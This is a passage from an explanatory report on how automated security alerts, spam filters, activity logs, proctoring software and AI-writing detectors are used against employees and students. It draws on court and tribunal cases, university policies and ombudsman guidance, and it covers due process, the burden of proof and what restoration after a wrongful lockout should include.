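On 18 March 2014 a trial court ordered the utility authority to pay the other side's legal fees, about $1 million according to The Law for Lawyers Today (2017). Two days later the clerk emailed the order to the authority's lawyers, Odom & Barlow, and the firm's server accepted the message, according to the clerk's log. The lawyers said they never saw the email, and they learned of the order too late to appeal. In May they asked the trial court to reissue the order to restart the appeal deadline. The trial court refused, and the appeals court upheld the refusal.

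Florida courts can grant relief for "excusable neglect", which may include a clerical error or "a system gone awry". But this system was working as the firm had set it up. Since 2011 the filter had permanently deleted suspected spam without telling the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's IT consultant, had warned that it was unreliable and would catch legitimate messages, and had recommended an outside filtering service, which the firm didn't want to pay for. The firm also kept no email logs, to save disk space, so nobody could be certain what had happened to the message. The judges concluded that a conscious decision to run a defective system to save money couldn't be excusable neglect.

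The judges also held that the lawyers should have been checking the court's online records. A paralegal on the other side checked them every three weeks, and checking that often would have revealed the order in time. The opposing lawyer had also proposed a joint request to make sure the case hadn't been forgotten, but Odom & Barlow had declined.

A firm that kept logs, checked the court's records and lost one message to a vendor's faulty update would have a better case, because its system would have malfunctioned. It still couldn't count on relief, since the judges cited several federal decisions that held lawyers to their duty to check the records regardless of what had happened to their email. In July 2025 the same court again refused relief, this time to homeowners whose law firm had missed a deadline. Kelsey (2025), in *Hanniford, Hanniford v. United Services Automobile Association*,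 wrote for the court that it regretted the effect on the homeowners.

In both cases the lawyers made the mistake and their clients bore the loss. An employee whose appeal form sits in an employer's quarantine is in a similar position, because the employee had no say in how the filter works. The Florida case strongly supports holding suspicious messages and telling the recipient, so that someone can still release them. Once the filter has deleted a message and the deadline has passed, the IT department cannot restore the message or extend the deadline.

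### What restoration should include

Re-enabling an account doesn't restore what the person lost while it was disabled, so the organisation has to work out what that was.

Diallo lost three weeks' pay. An employer can easily calculate back pay for someone on a salary, but a courier's lost income has to be estimated. If a courier earned €160, €180, €150 and €190 on the last four weekends, the average of €170 is a fair starting point for a weekend lost to a block. The platform should add any bonus the courier missed because of the gap, and make sure the gap doesn't lower a rating that affects future work.

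Extending a deadline by the length of the lockout can be too little. Suppose a student loses access from 18:00 until midnight, when an essay is due. A six-hour extension would end at 06:00, so the student would have to work through the night. The extension should also start when the student learns that the account works again, since the Colorado mother could have kept waiting for an account that was already active. If a filter held back a letter that set a deadline, the time should run from the day the recipient got the letter.

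An employer or university can extend its own deadlines, but not a court's. It can give the person a signed statement of when the lockout began and ended, in time for them to ask the court for an extension. If the court refuses, financial compensation may be the only remedy left.

The organisation has to correct the record that triggered the action and any others that the lockout affected, such as a personnel file that shows an unexplained absence or a risk score that still counts the false alarm. It should keep the original entries, because the person may later need to prove that the lockout happened, and attach each correction to its entry so that anyone who opens either sees both.

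Everyone who heard about the suspicion should be told that it was wrong. Diallo, whose co-workers had seen guards walk him out, told ABC that he could tell they were suspicious. The correction should come from someone at least as senior as whoever spread the original message. It should say plainly that the person did nothing wrong, because a phrase like "the matter is closed" leaves room for doubt. The correction should go only to people who knew whom the suspicion concerned, or it will spread the story further. The person affected should see the wording first and be able to object to it.

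What an organisation owes is less clear when the lockout was justified. A courier whose account was hijacked loses the same weekend's pay as one locked out by mistake, and may be just as blameless. The platform can reasonably reply that the thief caused the loss. Extending a deadline is usually easy for an organisation, so it should do that for any innocent account holder. Back pay is harder to settle, but the platform's argument applies only to the time it needed to make the account safe. If the courier reported the problem on Friday evening and the support desk didn't open until Monday, most of the loss came from the platform's decision to have nobody on duty.

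## How far can a security alert count against an employee?

Restoring an employee's account settles the matter only if the employer accepts that the employee did nothing wrong. Otherwise the alert may end up in a disciplinary file, and the employer has to show that a particular person broke a rule. An alert is rarely enough to show that by itself. At most it establishes that an account or device did something, such as sending 300 files to a private email address, but not who was using it, what they meant to do or whether they knew of a rule against it.

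### Who was using the account?

On 26 August 2024 a property manager at an Australian estate agency had a panic attack on the way to an inspection, saw her doctor and went home. HRD's *Unauthorised remote access?* reports the agency's claim that someone logged in to her work account remotely at 3:26 p.m., 24 minutes after the appointment ended, and approved the login with an app on her phone. The agency also claimed that emails, calendar entries and documents then disappeared. A week later it called her to a meeting without warning, put the allegation to her and dismissed her on the spot. She denied it and offered the agency her laptop to examine, but it declined.

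The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ruled in her favour in 2025. The agency's IT consultant had produced no underlying data showing that anything had been deleted, or by whom. The freelance writer Mike Toten adds that two managers might also have had access to her account, and that her sister, who was with her that afternoon, said the employee hadn't used her phone or laptop. The Commission said the agency should have suspended her and examined the laptop, and awarded her A$9,231.

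An approval from a registered phone is better evidence than a password, because a thief needs the phone or has to trick its owner. But it still identifies only the phone, not who used it.

Employers can often fill this gap with evidence from outside the security system. Workplace Law's *Celebrity search* describes a personal banker whom ANZ Bank dismissed for looking up customers without a business reason, among them her brother, a colleague and a celebrity. She said somebody must have taken her password from a drawer. The Commission rejected this explanation in 2021 because she was the only employee at work for every search, staff had to change their passwords every 60 days, and the searches fell in short gaps between her own legitimate ones. The timing is probably the strongest of these points, because a colleague who copied each new password from the drawer would still have had to use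 her account repeatedly between her tasks without her noticing.

Shared passwords make attribution much harder. In December 2024 someone forwarded a manager's confidential email about phasing a casual worker out of the roster to that worker's private address. The employer accused him of accessing the manager's account and dismissed him. Three days later his mother, who worked at the same store, wrote that she had done it. HRD's *Workplace email privacy* reports that the employer lost the case. The worker had benefited from the email and shown it to a colleague, which made him an obvious suspect but didn't prove that he had accessed the manager's account.

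### Intent and the rule

Even an accurate record about the right person may not show what that person intended. James Loudermill, a security guard for the Cleveland school board, stated on his job application that he had no felony conviction. The board later found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty. He said he had thought the offence was only a misdemeanour. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court noted that the dismissal depended on whether he had lied, which the conviction alone couldn't prove. His explanation was plausible, since he had received only a fine and a suspended sentence.

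Alerts about files leaving a company raise the same problem. Amazon dismissed Colin Petrie, an Australian technician, partly for emailing training material, policies and shift information to himself and his union. Information Age's *Sacked Australian Amazon worker wins job back* reports that the Commission found he had sent them, but considered this minor and harmless and ordered Amazon to take him back. HRD's *HR professional fired for sending confidential data to personal email* describes an HR worker who sent data on 93 colleagues to his home address and blamed a faulty laptop. The Commission didn't believe him, and he lost. Cyber Daily reports that another employee, who feared dismissal, sent 198 work emails to her private account. Her employer said they contained about 80% of its client data, and it won the case even though she apparently meant no harm.

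A data-loss alert would look much the same in all three cases. An employer has to read the file list and hear the employee's explanation before it can tell a case like Petrie from the other two.

The employee also needs to have known the rule. Spy software at a British accountancy firm recorded an administrator, Ms Lanuszka, spending 84 minutes over two days on websites unrelated to her work. The firm dismissed her, and a tribunal awarded her more than £14,000 (BBC, *Woman's online shopping at work not sackable offence, judge rules*). *Spying or supervising?* (Pimblett, 2025) notes that the firm had previously permitted personal use. Activity data can still justify a dismissal if it covers a longer period and the employee can't explain it. The insurer IAG won such a case in 2023 with evidence of extended periods without work (Harwood Andrews, *Woman fired after a cyber review into her work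 from home activity*).

Doubts about these questions add up. Suppose an investigator is 99% sure that files left the company, 90% sure that the employee sent them, 80% sure that she had no permission and 80% sure that she knew the rule. If each estimate is conditional on the earlier claims being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 57%. The investigator could feel fairly confident at every step and still have a weak case. Calling the employee's manager to ask about permission would reduce the doubt far more than a better detector would.

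### From the alert to the hearing

In January 2025 BT's corporate investigations team searched about three months of Teams messages from a Dundee call centre for language of concern. BT dismissed twelve employees as a result. One of them, Jack Caird, brought a claim, which the Employment Tribunals (Scotland) decided in *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* (2025).

The search found a message in which Caird had called a colleague an "Arab", followed by a swear word. "Arabs" is a nickname for Dundee United supporters. The colleague was one, and Caird supported the rival club. Caird could have explained this, but his line manager showed him the messages in a 15-minute video call and suspended him without asking for an explanation. Two days later the manager wrote that the security team's evidence was "clearly a serious breach" and recommended a charge of gross misconduct.

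The manager who held the disciplinary hearing accepted the explanation about football but dismissed Caird anyway. He relied on a sceptical comment about the length of Islamophobia Awareness Month and on Caird's failure to report colleagues' offensive replies, although BT had never charged him with failing to report anyone. The appeal manager then revived the football charge. Both managers also overlooked another of Caird's messages, included in the security team's report, which supported his account of the comment.

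The tribunal found the dismissal unfair and awarded £10,926, including a 10% increase in the compensatory part because BT had been careless about telling Caird the charges.

British tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated reasonably, and whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses. They don't decide whether the employee was guilty, so an employer that made an honest mistake can still win. BT lost because it had hardly investigated. The Australian commission decides for itself whether the misconduct probably happened.

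A fair investigation that starts with an alert would go roughly like this:

1. The security team copies the alert and the logs behind it, and gives them to an investigator who had no part in raising the alert.
2. The investigator checks who could have used the account, with the help of staff rotas, door records and the device itself.
3. The investigator asks the employee for an explanation and follows it up, before anyone decides how serious the case is.
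4. If there is still a case to answer, the employer sends the employee precise charges and the evidence, including anything that helps the employee.
5. After allowing time to prepare, a second manager hears the employee and decides on those charges alone, with reasons for each.
6. A third manager, who took no part in the earlier stages, hears any appeal.

The analyst who interpreted the logs should appear as a witness and not help decide the case, since the employee may want to argue that the analyst misread them. The investigator shouldn't hold the hearing either, because someone who has recommended a charge will find it hard to consider the defence with an open mind.

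BT used three different managers, but the first treated the security team's report as proof, and the other two read it so loosely that they missed a message in Caird's favour. The employer could guard against this by asking the manager at the hearing to write down what evidence supports each charge apart from the alert.

### Locked out, suspended or dismissed

An employer can respond to an alert in four main ways, and the more the employee stands to lose, the more the employer should do before acting.

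| Measure | Before it starts | Once it is in force |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling access | No hearing if the threat is urgent | Prompt check; other work and pay continue |
| Suspending with pay | Initial facts, a specific reason and a look at alternatives | Regular review; as short as possible |
| Suspending without pay | Legal advice in Britain; for US public employers, strong independent grounds or a chance to reply | A prompt hearing |
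| Dismissing | Charges, evidence, a chance to reply and a finding | An appeal |

Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, advises employers not to suspend anyone automatically. They should first gather some facts, and then suspend only if they reasonably believe it would protect the investigation, the business, other staff or the person under investigation. But if software disables an office worker's only login and her manager tells her to stay at home until IT has finished, she is in effect suspended, though nobody has weighed up the reasons. Acas's alternatives to suspension include removing access to a single system, which is the same idea as partial containment.

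The employer should tell the suspended person that it hasn't concluded that they did anything wrong, explain what happens next and name someone they can contact. Acas also recommends checking that the employer has up-to-date contact details, which matters more than usual when the person has just lost their work email. The person has a legal right to bring a companion to a disciplinary hearing but not to an investigation meeting, although Acas considers it good practice to allow one there too.

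Pay should continue. Acas' *Pay and holiday* warns that an employer who reduces or stops it risks legal action even if the contract appears to allow this.

In the United States, the Constitution protects public employees who can be dismissed only for cause. Most private employees have no such protection. Under *Loudermill*, an employer must give a protected employee notice of the charges, an explanation of its evidence and a chance to give their side before dismissing them. This hearing, which the Supreme Court described as "an initial check against mistaken decisions", can be short because a fuller one follows. If keeping the employee at work would be a significant hazard, the employer can suspend them with pay.

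Two justices thought this might be too little when the facts are in dispute. Justice Brennan wrote that if the records were wrong, for example, an employee might deserve a chance to produce contrary records or even confront an accuser before losing the job. His view isn't the Court's rule, but it suits security alerts well, because an employee has little chance of rebutting a log by denial alone but may be able to do so by having the laptop examined.

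In *Gilbert v. Homar*, the case of the arrested university police officer, the Court rejected the idea that *Loudermill* always entitles a suspended employee to pay. But the Court relied on the independence of the police who had charged the officer. The team that confirms a security alert is usually less independent, because it works for the employer and uses the same software that raised the alert.

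Homar's later treatment also shows how a hearing can fail. When university officials finally met him, they said they had received "very serious" information from the state police, but didn't tell him that it included a confession he had allegedly made, so he couldn't respond to it. According to the US Supreme Court, they demoted him to groundskeeper five days later because of the alleged confession. He saw the police report only before a further meeting with the university's president, who upheld the demotion. The Court wasn't asked whether the first meeting was fair, but it would be hard to say that the officials explained their evidence to him there.

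Disabling an employee's access can also end their job, even if nobody decided to dismiss them. The Australian commission treated it as a dismissal when a bakery removed its head baker from the WhatsApp group it used for rosters, according to Mondaq's *Removal from WhatsApp groups used for rostering can amount to dismissal*. In a later case, in March 2026, the commission held that an employer hadn't dismissed an employee by changing her system password and removing her from a WhatsApp group, as HRD's *Casual worker loses unfair dismissal bid after WhatsApp group removal* reports. An employer that locks someone out of its shift-booking system should therefore offer them another way to get shifts.

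### Limits on the monitoring behind the evidence

An employee can also object to how the employer got its evidence. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man who had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007, then asked him to explain his internet use. He said he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later, the company showed him a 45-page transcript that included conversations with his brother and his fiancée. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use.

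The court ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. National courts should consider:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which need to be weightier for reading content;
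4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what the consequences were for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared;
6. whether the employee had adequate safeguards, in particular against the employer reading content without prior notice.

The man had signed a copy of the rule against personal use, but it included no warning that the company might read his messages. The Romanian courts had mentioned risks such as damage to IT systems and leaked trade secrets. The judges in Strasbourg called these risks theoretical, because nobody had suggested that he had exposed the company to any of them.

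Ordinary security logging meets these criteria fairly well. A record that 300 files went to a private address concerns the flow of data and can lead to a narrow search of those files. Reading six months of the employee's messages to find out whether she was unhappy at work would be much harder to justify. Employers who introduce monitoring to stop intruders and then use it to check timekeeping may have difficulty meeting the fifth criterion.

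An employee who wins a privacy case doesn't necessarily get the job back. The court awarded Bărbulescu €1,365 in costs but refused his claim for nearly €60,000 in lost wages, because it saw no causal link between the violation and the loss. Secret monitoring can also be lawful. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden cameras at supermarket tills, where the employer had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft.

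German employees can influence the monitoring before it begins if they have elected a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The labour courts read "designed to" as "capable of", so the right covers most security software that logs what named users do, even if the employer only wants to catch hackers. The employer can't introduce the software unless the council agrees or, if they can't reach agreement, a conciliation committee decides in the employer's favour.

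A works council can use this right to negotiate who may see alerts, when the security team may link an alert to a named employee, and whether HR may use alerts at all. The resulting agreement can also set out what the software may do at night, so that nobody has to consult the council during an attack. The employer must also hear the council before any dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

German courts don't automatically exclude evidence that an employer gathered in breach of these rules. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court refused to consider data from a keylogger, a program that recorded everything an employee typed, because the employer had installed it without concrete suspicion. But in 2023 it held that a works agreement can't itself prevent a court from considering evidence. So an employee who has deliberately stolen data can't count on a breach of the agreement to prevent their dismissal.

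### Should the employer warn the suspect?

An employer that suspects an employee of theft has good reasons to move quickly and say nothing. A warning could give the employee time to wipe a laptop, copy more files or agree on a story with an accomplice. Acas accepts that an employer may suspend someone over concerns that evidence could be damaged. Some investigators also prefer unprepared answers because they think these are more likely to be honest.

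The employee's strongest reason for wanting early notice is that evidence of innocence disappears too. The property manager could name her doctor and her sister because the agency confronted her a week after the event. After five months she might not have remembered where she was, and the phone company or building manager might have deleted records that could have helped her. An innocent person surprised by a question about a file transfer last March may also guess wrongly, and then seem to have lied when the investigator produces the log.

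In the Fair Work Commission case *Mr Gary Dickman v Ventia Australia Pty Ltd* (2024), the employer's secrecy continued into the disciplinary process. Ventia, a contractor at an Australian defence base, had obtained an email suggesting that Dickman, one of its managers there, had passed on confidential information over lunch. It suspended him with pay and told him that somebody had accused him of disclosing confidential information, but didn't say who had accused him or what the information was. A formal letter a week later listed the kinds of information he had allegedly disclosed and gave him four days to reply, but didn't mention the email. The commission found his dismissal unfair because a possibility or reasonable suspicion of misconduct wasn't enough, although it criticised him for a lack of candour. The case involved a leaked email rather than a security alert, but an employer with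 a suspicious log may be tempted to do the same.

Secrecy is easiest to defend while the employer is securing evidence. Software can block file transfers at once, and a technician can usually copy the logs and the laptop's disk within a day or two. After that the employee can no longer destroy much, so most of the reason for secrecy is gone. The employer can still hide an informant's name while showing the employee what the informant supplied. If the employer suspects an accomplice, it may need longer, but someone outside the investigation should approve the delay and set an end date.

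At the first interview, the investigator can ask an open question, such as what the employee did with the client files that week, and then show the log before the meeting ends. This keeps some of the value of an unprepared answer and lets an innocent person correct a mistaken memory before anyone calls it a lie.

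## How far can a security alert count against a student?

An employer can keep paying an employee while it looks into an alert, but a university can't as easily make up for an exam a student has missed. One login usually opens the student's email, the learning platform, the library and the enrolment system. A student who loses that login in exam season may be unable to hand in coursework, sit an online exam or look up where the next paper exam takes place.

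The university can also use the alert later as evidence that the student cheated or broke the computing rules. It then has to show who did what, often from records not designed for that purpose.

### Closing an account in an emergency

Universities have good reasons to disconnect a suspect device at once. Thousands of students connect their own devices to the same network, so one infected laptop can disrupt teaching for everyone. Fresno State's *Disconnect Policy* (2003) justifies emergency disconnection by citing how fast and sophisticated attacks are. The University of Pennsylvania's *Policy on Computer Disconnection from PennNet* (1999) says that intrusions had already limited whole departments' ability to teach, and that staff sometimes couldn't find the owner of a compromised machine.

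Under UC Santa Cruz's *Procedures for Blocking Network Access*, staff block a device at once if the threat is immediate or the impact is severe. Otherwise, they first warn the responsible IT contact and block the device only if they don't hear within two days that someone is dealing with the problem.

Universities differ more in what happens after the block. Pennsylvania's policy, which is still in its 2025–26 catalogue, covers computers but not accounts. A senior IT official or a deputy decides whether the threat justifies disconnection. The owner can appeal in writing on the ground that the disconnection harms their academic work more than the threat warrants. The university must reconnect the computer if the appeals subcommittee hasn't begun its review within five working days, or thirty if staff can document actual harm. No time limit applies once the review has begun. The subcommittee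 includes the vice president for computing and the information security officer, or their deputies, who may be defending their own decision.

The University of Alabama in Huntsville has a shorter time limit. Under its *Emergency Interim Procedures*, a student who loses access to university resources gets written reasons and can dispute them with the dean of students within two business days.

At the University of North Carolina Asheville, the chief information officer may suspend a student's access for "as long as necessary" to protect the university's computing resources. The university's *Computing & Network Usage* then requires the officer to report the alleged violation to the student conduct office "as soon as practicable". Another version of the rule, in the student handbook, also gives the student a meeting with the officer on request and a right to appeal. The conduct referral makes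 sense for a student who attacked the network, but a student whose account was hijacked may have broken no rule and should be able to get the account back without a conduct case.

St. Mary's College of Maryland links the two processes even more closely. If it disables an account over a suspected violation, the account stays disabled until the IT office learns the outcome of the conduct hearing. The length of the lockout then depends on the conduct office's schedule, even if the account became safe on the first day.

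Some universities also use loss of access as a penalty. The University of Lancashire's *Rules for the Use of IT Facilities* (2025) allow a ban of up to 7 days for a minor breach, up to 14 days if a meeting establishes a breach, and up to 30 days for another breach within a year. In the most serious cases, the ban can last until disciplinary proceedings end. The facilities include Microsoft 365 and the learning platform Blackboard, so a 14-day ban could cover a whole exam period. Students can appeal to the director of the IT and library service, but the rules set no deadline for an answer.

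Under the University of Cambridge's published procedure, which dates from 2022, an authorised officer can suspend a student's access summarily, but the student can insist on a panel instead. The panel only has to meet "as soon as practicable", but the student then has seven days to respond to its finding and 28 days to appeal against a sentence.

None of these deadlines would help much with an exam. If software disables an account at 18:00 on Friday, a deadline of two business days falls on Tuesday, and one of five working days falls on the following Friday. A student with an online exam on Monday morning needs another way to sit it. Oakwood University told students in 2023 that it had arranged for them to submit assignments by email or in person, and had encouraged staff to set work on paper. A student who can't sign in could take the exam on paper under supervision, and the university could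 decide later whether the result counts.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, has guidance that would fit such a case. The OIA's *Part B*, on non-academic discipline, treats restricted access to services and temporary suspension as precautions, and says that universities should tell students these measures are not findings of guilt. Suspension should be a last resort, and the university should take into account upcoming assessments and any time limits on the student's visa. It should tell the student why they are being suspended and for how long, let them challenge the decision, and review it periodically even if they don't challenge it.

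### When the hearing can wait

American public schools and state universities also have constitutional duties. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered the case of several students who were suspended from public schools in Columbus, Ohio, for up to ten days without a hearing. One of them, Dwight Lopez, said he had been a bystander during a lunchroom disturbance.

The Court ruled five to four for the students. Before a short suspension, a school must normally tell the student the charge. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the student's side. But if the student's presence is a continuing danger to people or property, or an ongoing threat to teaching, the school can remove the student first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable.

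A hijacked account that is spreading malware fits this exception fairly well, although the justices were considering students in school buildings. An old alert about a finished download does not, because there is no continuing danger. It is also uncertain how long a lockout must last before it counts as a loss of education. An hour in the holidays probably wouldn't count, but a week without the learning platform might.

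The hearing that *Goss* requires can be very simple. For suspensions of up to ten days, the school generally needn't allow lawyers or witnesses, and an official can hear the student within minutes of the incident. A university that locks an account overnight could therefore satisfy much of this duty by phoning the student the next morning, provided that the caller can explain the evidence and restore the account.

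### The logs at Dartmouth

Dartmouth is a private university, so *Goss* didn't bind it when its medical school accused students of cheating in 2021. According to the New York Times' *Online Cheating Charges Upend Dartmouth Medical School* (2021), students had taken remote exams on a device running ExamSoft, which stopped them from opening study materials. The school required them to keep a backup device nearby. After a faculty member reported possible cheating in January, administrators suspected that some students had used the backup device to look things up on Canvas, the university's learning platform.

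The technology staff searched Canvas records for 18 exams, covering more than 3,000 individual sittings. They looked for activity on a course's home page and then on a study page related to an exam question. Sean McNamara, the senior director of information security, said this was the pattern of "essentially a human reading the content". The search found 38 possible cases. The committee soon dropped some of them because a professor had told students to use Canvas. In March, it accused 17 students.

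A web page can contact its server when nobody is looking at it. Suppose a student opens a practice quiz on a tablet on Monday evening and leaves the page open. During Tuesday's exam, the tablet is in a bag and the page refreshes itself. Canvas records the student's name, the quiz and the time, much as it would if the student were reading the quiz. Geisel students said they often had dozens of Canvas pages open and rarely logged out. The New York Times examined Canvas's code and found instances where the system generated activity data while nobody was using the device.

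The school said it had already discounted automated activity, but a rare coincidence is still likely to occur somewhere in 3,000 sittings. If background activity matched the suspicious pattern in one sitting out of a hundred, the search would produce about 30 cases without any cheating.

It was hard for the accused students to show this. According to documents the newspaper reviewed, they didn't receive complete logs, the wording of the exam questions or the time spent on each page. They also didn't learn whether Canvas had classed the activity as automatic. Students said they had less than 48 hours to respond, or two minutes to speak at an online hearing. The dean, Duane Compton, said the school had given them all the data it based the charges on.

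The school dismissed seven cases. The other ten students received penalties ranging from a failed course to expulsion, and nine of them had pleaded guilty. One of the nine, Sirey Zhang, said he hadn't cheated but pleaded guilty after the student affairs office suggested this would lead to a better outcome. Compton denied that the office had advised students who said they were innocent to plead guilty. A guilty plea is weak evidence of cheating if the student believes that denying the charge will lead to a harsher penalty.

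Compton argued that the dismissals showed how careful the committee had been. But at least two students had to tell the committee themselves that it had mistaken automated activity for cheating. According to EFF, which campaigned for the students, only those with access to technical experts had their charges dropped quickly.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Dartmouth dismisses online cheating allegations against med students* reports that Compton dismissed the remaining charges on 9 June. He cited new information from the company behind Canvas, whose documentation had already warned against using the logs alone for high-stakes analysis of individual users. The school had therefore expelled or suspended students on evidence it later abandoned, although the dismissals don't prove that nobody cheated. Its new rule that students should log out of Canvas on every device before an exam would make any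 later activity much more informative.

### What an exam reviewer sees

Proctoring software typically records a student's webcam, microphone and screen during a remote exam, and marks moments when the student's face leaves the picture, a second person appears, someone speaks or the student looks away for a long time. Some products combine these marks into a suspicion score. The reviewer usually gets a timeline of the marked moments and can play the recording around each one.

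A clip might show a student looking down to the left for eight seconds. The reviewer can't see whether there are notes on the desk, a cat on the floor or nothing. A student who has a tic or shares a bedroom may get many such flags without cheating. Watching some of the unflagged recording would also help, because a student who looks down to the left throughout the exam, including during the instructions, probably does so when thinking.

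The absence of a flag isn't reliable evidence either. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans and colleagues had 30 volunteers take an exam monitored by Proctorio, and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a university could punish nervous students and still miss well-prepared cheaters.

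Reviewers may also never watch the recordings. The proctoring company ProctorU announced in 2021 that it would stop selling software-only monitoring, and said that institutions reviewed only about one in ten of the sessions its software had flagged. The EU's AI Act will require competent human oversight of such systems, but an unreviewed flag shouldn't count against a student in any country.

### Messages on school accounts

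Schools also monitor what pupils write day to day. Gaggle, the service that generated the alerts in Polk County, covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts, according to Fortune (2025).

Companies seldom publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from one district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. Officials also say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school might well accept many false alarms to find one child in danger, as long as a false alarm leads to no more than a short conversation.

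In Lawrence, the principal's office summoned students from a photography class because Gaggle had apparently detected nudity in their pictures. The system had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, removing the evidence they needed to defend themselves. They could prove the mistake only because some of them had copies on their own devices. Quarantining the files would have kept the pictures out of circulation and still let a reviewer look at them.

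A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee faced far worse consequences. In August 2023, after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, she wrote in a chat that on Thursday "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her family says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

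The girl had written the words, so better phrase detection wouldn't have prevented this. Preventing it required someone to read the conversation and ask what she meant. But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves them little opportunity to ask. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". People's response to the alert did most of the harm, as it did with the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County.

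A school can't always control whether an alert reaches the police. In Florida, Snapchat's own software detected a girl's joke about school shootings in a private post, and the company alerted the FBI. Officers arrested her at school within hours.

Students in Lawrence have sued their school district over its use of the program Gaggle. The district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district didn't tell the court it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods.

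### A score treated as proof

Universities' experience with AI-writing detectors, though these aren't security software, shows what can happen when staff treat a software score as a finding. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents according to which Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the breaches it confirmed involved AI.

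These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, about 600 concerned something else. If half of the confirmed breaches involved AI, the other half must have come from those 600, so there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. But if a quarter of all referrals were dismissed, 4,500 remained. The total may be too high, as ACU says, or many referrals may have ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. The number of wrongly accused students remains unknown, and ACU wouldn't comment on it.

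Turnitin, the plagiarism software company that made the detector, warns universities not to punish students on the score alone. ACU (2023) gave its staff similar advice within weeks of the tool's release. ACU says it immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the score, but Bergin cites emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. The tool rated one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for further evidence, they received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

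ACU switched off the indicator on 17 March 2025, which ACU (2025) described as a pilot. Lecturers can still refer students for suspected AI use, but they have to supply other evidence.

### What the university has to prove

In England and Wales, the OIA's *Good disciplinary procedures* puts the burden of proof on the university, which normally has to show that the misconduct is more likely than not to have happened. This requires evidence, not just a belief that something is likely. If fraudulent messages came from a student's account, the university therefore has to produce evidence that the student sent them, and the student shouldn't have to identify a hacker.

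Some universities apply strict liability, meaning a student can commit an offence without intending to. The OIA's *Part A*, on academic discipline, gives the example of a student who forgets she has notes in her pocket during an exam. Under strict liability, the university does not have to prove intent, but it still has to prove that this student brought in the notes or used the account. The OIA says universities should always hold a hearing or meeting when facts like these are in dispute.

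The OIA's *Casework note* on AI cases gives advice that also applies to security logs. Decision-makers should understand the strengths and limits of detection software and weigh its reports against other evidence. If the university relies on metadata, such as when someone edited a file, it should explain what it thinks the metadata shows and let the student respond. Under this advice, the Dartmouth committee would have needed to explain why it thought a person had opened each page.

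Universities don't always follow these principles. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university gave a student zero partly because the student "had not shown" that they wrote the work, which comes close to reversing the burden of proof. The OIA upheld that student's complaint and another in the same report, from an autistic student whose essay a detector had flagged. In the second case, the panel had read the essay itself, but it compared it with earlier work without showing the student everything it relied on. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

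A panel can also mistake an innocent remark for a confession. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English speaker who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native English speakers.

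The closest parallel to a security alert is a case about log-in records in the OIA's *Academic misconduct* (2023). A student finished an online exam in less than four minutes. Several classmates who had also been very fast admitted receiving the questions in a WhatsApp group. This student said they weren't in the group and had pasted in answers prepared beforehand, which staff had allowed. Their tutor confirmed that they didn't mix with the others on the course. The log was presumably accurate, but the student could have finished that quickly either by seeing the questions early or by pasting in prepared answers.

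The investigators had no training. They surprised the student with a mock exam during the meeting, and gave the student a higher penalty than the others because the student hadn't "confessed". The OIA found that they hadn't adequately explored the student's explanation. It recommended £6,000 in compensation, an apology and removing the finding from the student's record.

The universities' argument for acting quickly doesn't apply to proceedings like these, because the exam is already over. Dartmouth searched exams going back to the previous autumn and took about two months to bring charges, so it could have given students more than 48 hours to answer them. The OIA suggests finishing the investigation and formal stage within 60 days of telling the student about the allegation, and hearing any appeal within 30 days of the student submitting it. Those limits leave time to obtain complete logs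 and have someone independent interpret them.

A slow investigation can also do lasting harm. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student it had accused of using AI. Meanwhile, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. If a university needs longer than planned, it could at least release the marks that aren't in dispute and give the student a letter for employers saying that it has made no finding.

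## What must be recorded, and who may see it?

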